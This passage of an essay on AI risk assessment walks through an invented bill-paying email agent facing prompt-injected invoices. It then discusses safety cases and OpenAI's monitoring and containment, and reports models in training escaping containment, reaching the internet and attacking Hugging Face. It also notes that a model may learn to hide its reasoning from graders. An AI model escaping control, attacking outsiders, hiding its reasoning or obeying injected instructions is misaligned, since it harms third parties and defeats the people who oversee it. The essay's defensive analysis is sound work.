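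OpenAI's monitoring system partly has this problem because AI models do much of the checking. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, simple classifiers first look for suspicious patterns inside a model. An AI reviewer then examines what they flag, and another AI agent investigates further. The company also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the classifiers did not flag. If the classifiers miss 20 instances of misconduct, there is about a 64 per cent chance that the reviewer receives at least one of them. As with the random samples in election audits, nobody can predict which actions the sample will include. But random selection doesn't help if the reviewer also fails to recognise the misconduct.

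### An email agent that pays bills

In an invented example, a wholesaler with 40 employees gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox. The agent reads invoices, matches them with orders, answers suppliers and pays bills of up to £1,000 on working days. There are about 100 such bills a week, averaging £300. The agent's domain is invoices in English from suppliers whose bank accounts the staff have confirmed. The staff keep control of wages, taxes and any change to a supplier's bank details.

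The assessment starts from losses, as in STPA-Sec. The firm wants to avoid paying the wrong person, revealing confidential records, losing a supplier over an unpaid bill, and harming outsiders. It also uses Khlaaf's distinction between system requirements and safety requirements. In her example, a self-driving car has to get into the correct lane for a turn, but must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner too sharply. Likewise, the agent has to pay bills on time, but must not pay an account that the staff have not confirmed.

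The next step is to list the hazards, with accidental and hostile causes of each, and choose the safeguards.

| Hazard: the agent can... | Accidental cause | Hostile cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay an account to which the firm owes nothing | It misreads a blurred account number. | A forged invoice gives a thief's account. | A separate program pays only accounts on a confirmed list. |
| pay too much, or pay twice | It takes a reminder for a new bill. | Hidden text tells it to ignore the order. | The program compares each payment with an unpaid order and stops at £8,000 a day. |
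| send a supplier's records to somebody else | It attaches the wrong file. | An email asks it to forward a price list. | It can open only one supplier's records at a time and reply only to that supplier's registered address. |
| leave a bill unpaid | It files an invoice as junk. | Thousands of junk emails keep it busy. | Staff receive a daily list of unpaid orders. |
| interfere with an outsider's computer | It guesses a password to fetch a missing invoice. | An email tells it to attack a supplier's website. | It has no web browser and cannot run code. |

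The same safeguard addresses both causes in each row, which is a good reason to analyse them together. None of the safeguards relies on the model to obey an instruction. The firm could also tell the agent never to pay an unconfirmed account, which would probably prevent some accidents, but a hostile email may override that instruction. The GitHub example shows that the agent can follow the wrong instructions even if nobody means any harm.

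The comparison with orders matters because the agent might pay a £6,000 bill in six parts, each within its £1,000 limit. The safeguards also delay payment to a supplier who really has changed banks, and somebody has to telephone to confirm the new account.

To estimate the risk of accidents, the firm can run the agent on 3,000 old invoices without letting it pay anyone. If the agent makes no mistakes, the earlier calculation puts its error rate at no more than about 0.1 per cent, or five wrong payments among a year's 5,000 bills. At the average amount, those five would total £1,500, most of which the firm could probably recover. But if the invoices came from 60 suppliers, many had the same layout, so the tests weren't entirely independent. The result also doesn't cover new layouts that suppliers introduce after the test.

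Attacks need different tests. Suppose testers send 200 hostile emails and six make the agent attempt a forbidden payment. The 3 per cent success rate doesn't predict how often real attacks will work, because a thief who learns about those six will send more like them. A better test is to remove the model and let a tester send any command to the payment program. If the program refuses every forbidden payment, the firm has evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The firm can also stage a fraud to see whether its staff notice, which would be red teaming in the original sense.

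The remaining risk of accidental wrong payments would be about 4C in Khlaaf's index, where 4 means minor severity and C means occasional frequency. For most attacks, the firm has no sound basis for choosing a frequency letter. It can instead describe each attack as a scenario and calculate the loss.

| Scenario | Worst likely loss | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger sends emails with hidden instructions | Some late payments | The list of accounts is correct. |
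| A criminal controls a supplier's mailbox | That supplier's order records | Staff confirm new accounts by calling a number they already had. |
| An employee enters a false account and a false order | £8,000 | Somebody else checks the payments the next morning. |
| One hidden instruction works on every copy of the model | Late payments at all the vendor's customers on the same day | The other customers have similar safeguards. |

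The assessment is valid only while the conditions it describes stay the same. The firm should repeat it if the vendor changes the model, if somebody publishes a new attack, or if the agent gets a higher limit or a new tool. The firm should also investigate a refused payment, even though no money has left the account, because it may be the first sign of an attack or of a change in the agent's behaviour.

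A discovery about a model's abilities can have the same effect. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

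### Estimates and scenarios

The wholesaler can estimate the likelihood of events that happen often under fairly stable conditions, such as mistakes on routine invoices, false alarms, and errors that employees overlook. It can also estimate the likelihood of some attacks. Criminals send forged invoices to thousands of firms without targeting any one of them, so the number the wholesaler received last year is a reasonable guide to this year's until the criminals change their methods.

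Testers can partly estimate how well a safeguard withstands a specified attack. If ten skilled testers fail to defeat a payment program's safeguard in a week, attackers with the same skill and time will probably fail too. The result is much weaker evidence about a team with a year to spend, and it doesn't show whether such a team will try.

For several important risks, any estimate of likelihood would be mostly guesswork. These include a skilled criminal singling out this firm, a particular employee turning dishonest, somebody finding an instruction that works on every copy, and a new model misbehaving in a way nobody has seen before. For each one, the firm should assume that the event happens, as a security engineer would, and ask how large the loss would be.

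Scenarios alone don't tell the firm how much to spend, since it can always imagine a worse one. But it can calculate how likely an attack would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself. Suppose the daily limit costs £2,000 a year in staff time and reduces the worst loss from £400,000, the firm's whole bank balance, to £8,000. The break-even probability is

$$\frac{2{,}000}{400{,}000 - 8{,}000} \approx 0.5\%$$

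per year. The owners may have no idea whether the true figure is 1 per cent or 5, but they only need to believe that it is above 0.5. Another safeguard at the same price that removed the remaining £8,000 would pay for itself only if the yearly chance were above 25 per cent. The method works less well for harm without an obvious price, such as a death. It also leaves out losses to other people unless the firm deliberately includes them.

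### Safety cases and what they assume

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes this practice, which is common in aviation and nuclear power, for the most capable AI models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four kinds of argument a developer could use, including that a system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe and that the measures controlling it are strong enough.

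The wholesaler's argument relies on control. Even if an email fools the agent, the wholesaler argues, the agent can't pay an unconfirmed account. The evidence is the test in which somebody sent the payment program forbidden commands. But the argument also assumes that only two trusted employees can change the list of accounts. If a thief steals one employee's password, the conclusion is false even though the test result still holds. A sound safety case therefore has to state its security assumptions, give evidence for each, and specify what would invalidate the case.

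Safety cases traditionally concern systems that are ready for use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under test. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the attack to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

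On 28 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a leading model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

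According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use inside or outside the company. Many of them are meant to keep security assumptions true. Under them, developers should let models from the training run try to break out of the test environment, so that staff can close any gaps. They should also keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can overwrite. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. All these precautions treat the model as a potential attacker, even if its misbehaviour began as an accident of training.

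OpenAI has since tested some of the assumptions by using its strongest models to attack its rebuilt containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, groups the models' findings under escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. These findings help OpenAI make repairs, but they also show why a safety case can't treat containment as certain.

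The evidence for monitoring is better, though it comes from OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack and concluded that its new monitors would have caught it in time. OpenAI built the monitors after studying that attack, so we should expect them to do well on the replay. An escape in September is stronger evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured address service, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitors caught the escape after containment had failed, which is the reason for having both.

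OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, it relies more on alignment and other controls. A safety case therefore can't carry over unchanged from one stage to the next, because the model gains access that the earlier case depended on it not having.

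In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company followed them fully. He doubted they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he was uneasy about their reliance on lists. That reliance is a serious weakness, because a safety case can cover every listed risk and still miss an unlisted one. He also wanted attempted misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This is the same rule as investigating every refused payment, and it would warn developers before anyone was hurt.

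The guidelines don't specify how much harm to outsiders is acceptable. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan's complaint that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents, when it should first guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but he would judge unlimited damage very differently. The wholesaler can choose to risk £8,000 of its own money, whereas Hugging Face had no say in the risk that OpenAI's tests created for it. In November OpenAI said it believed that frontier training should have no live internet access. This partly meets Heelan's demand, provided the isolation holds.
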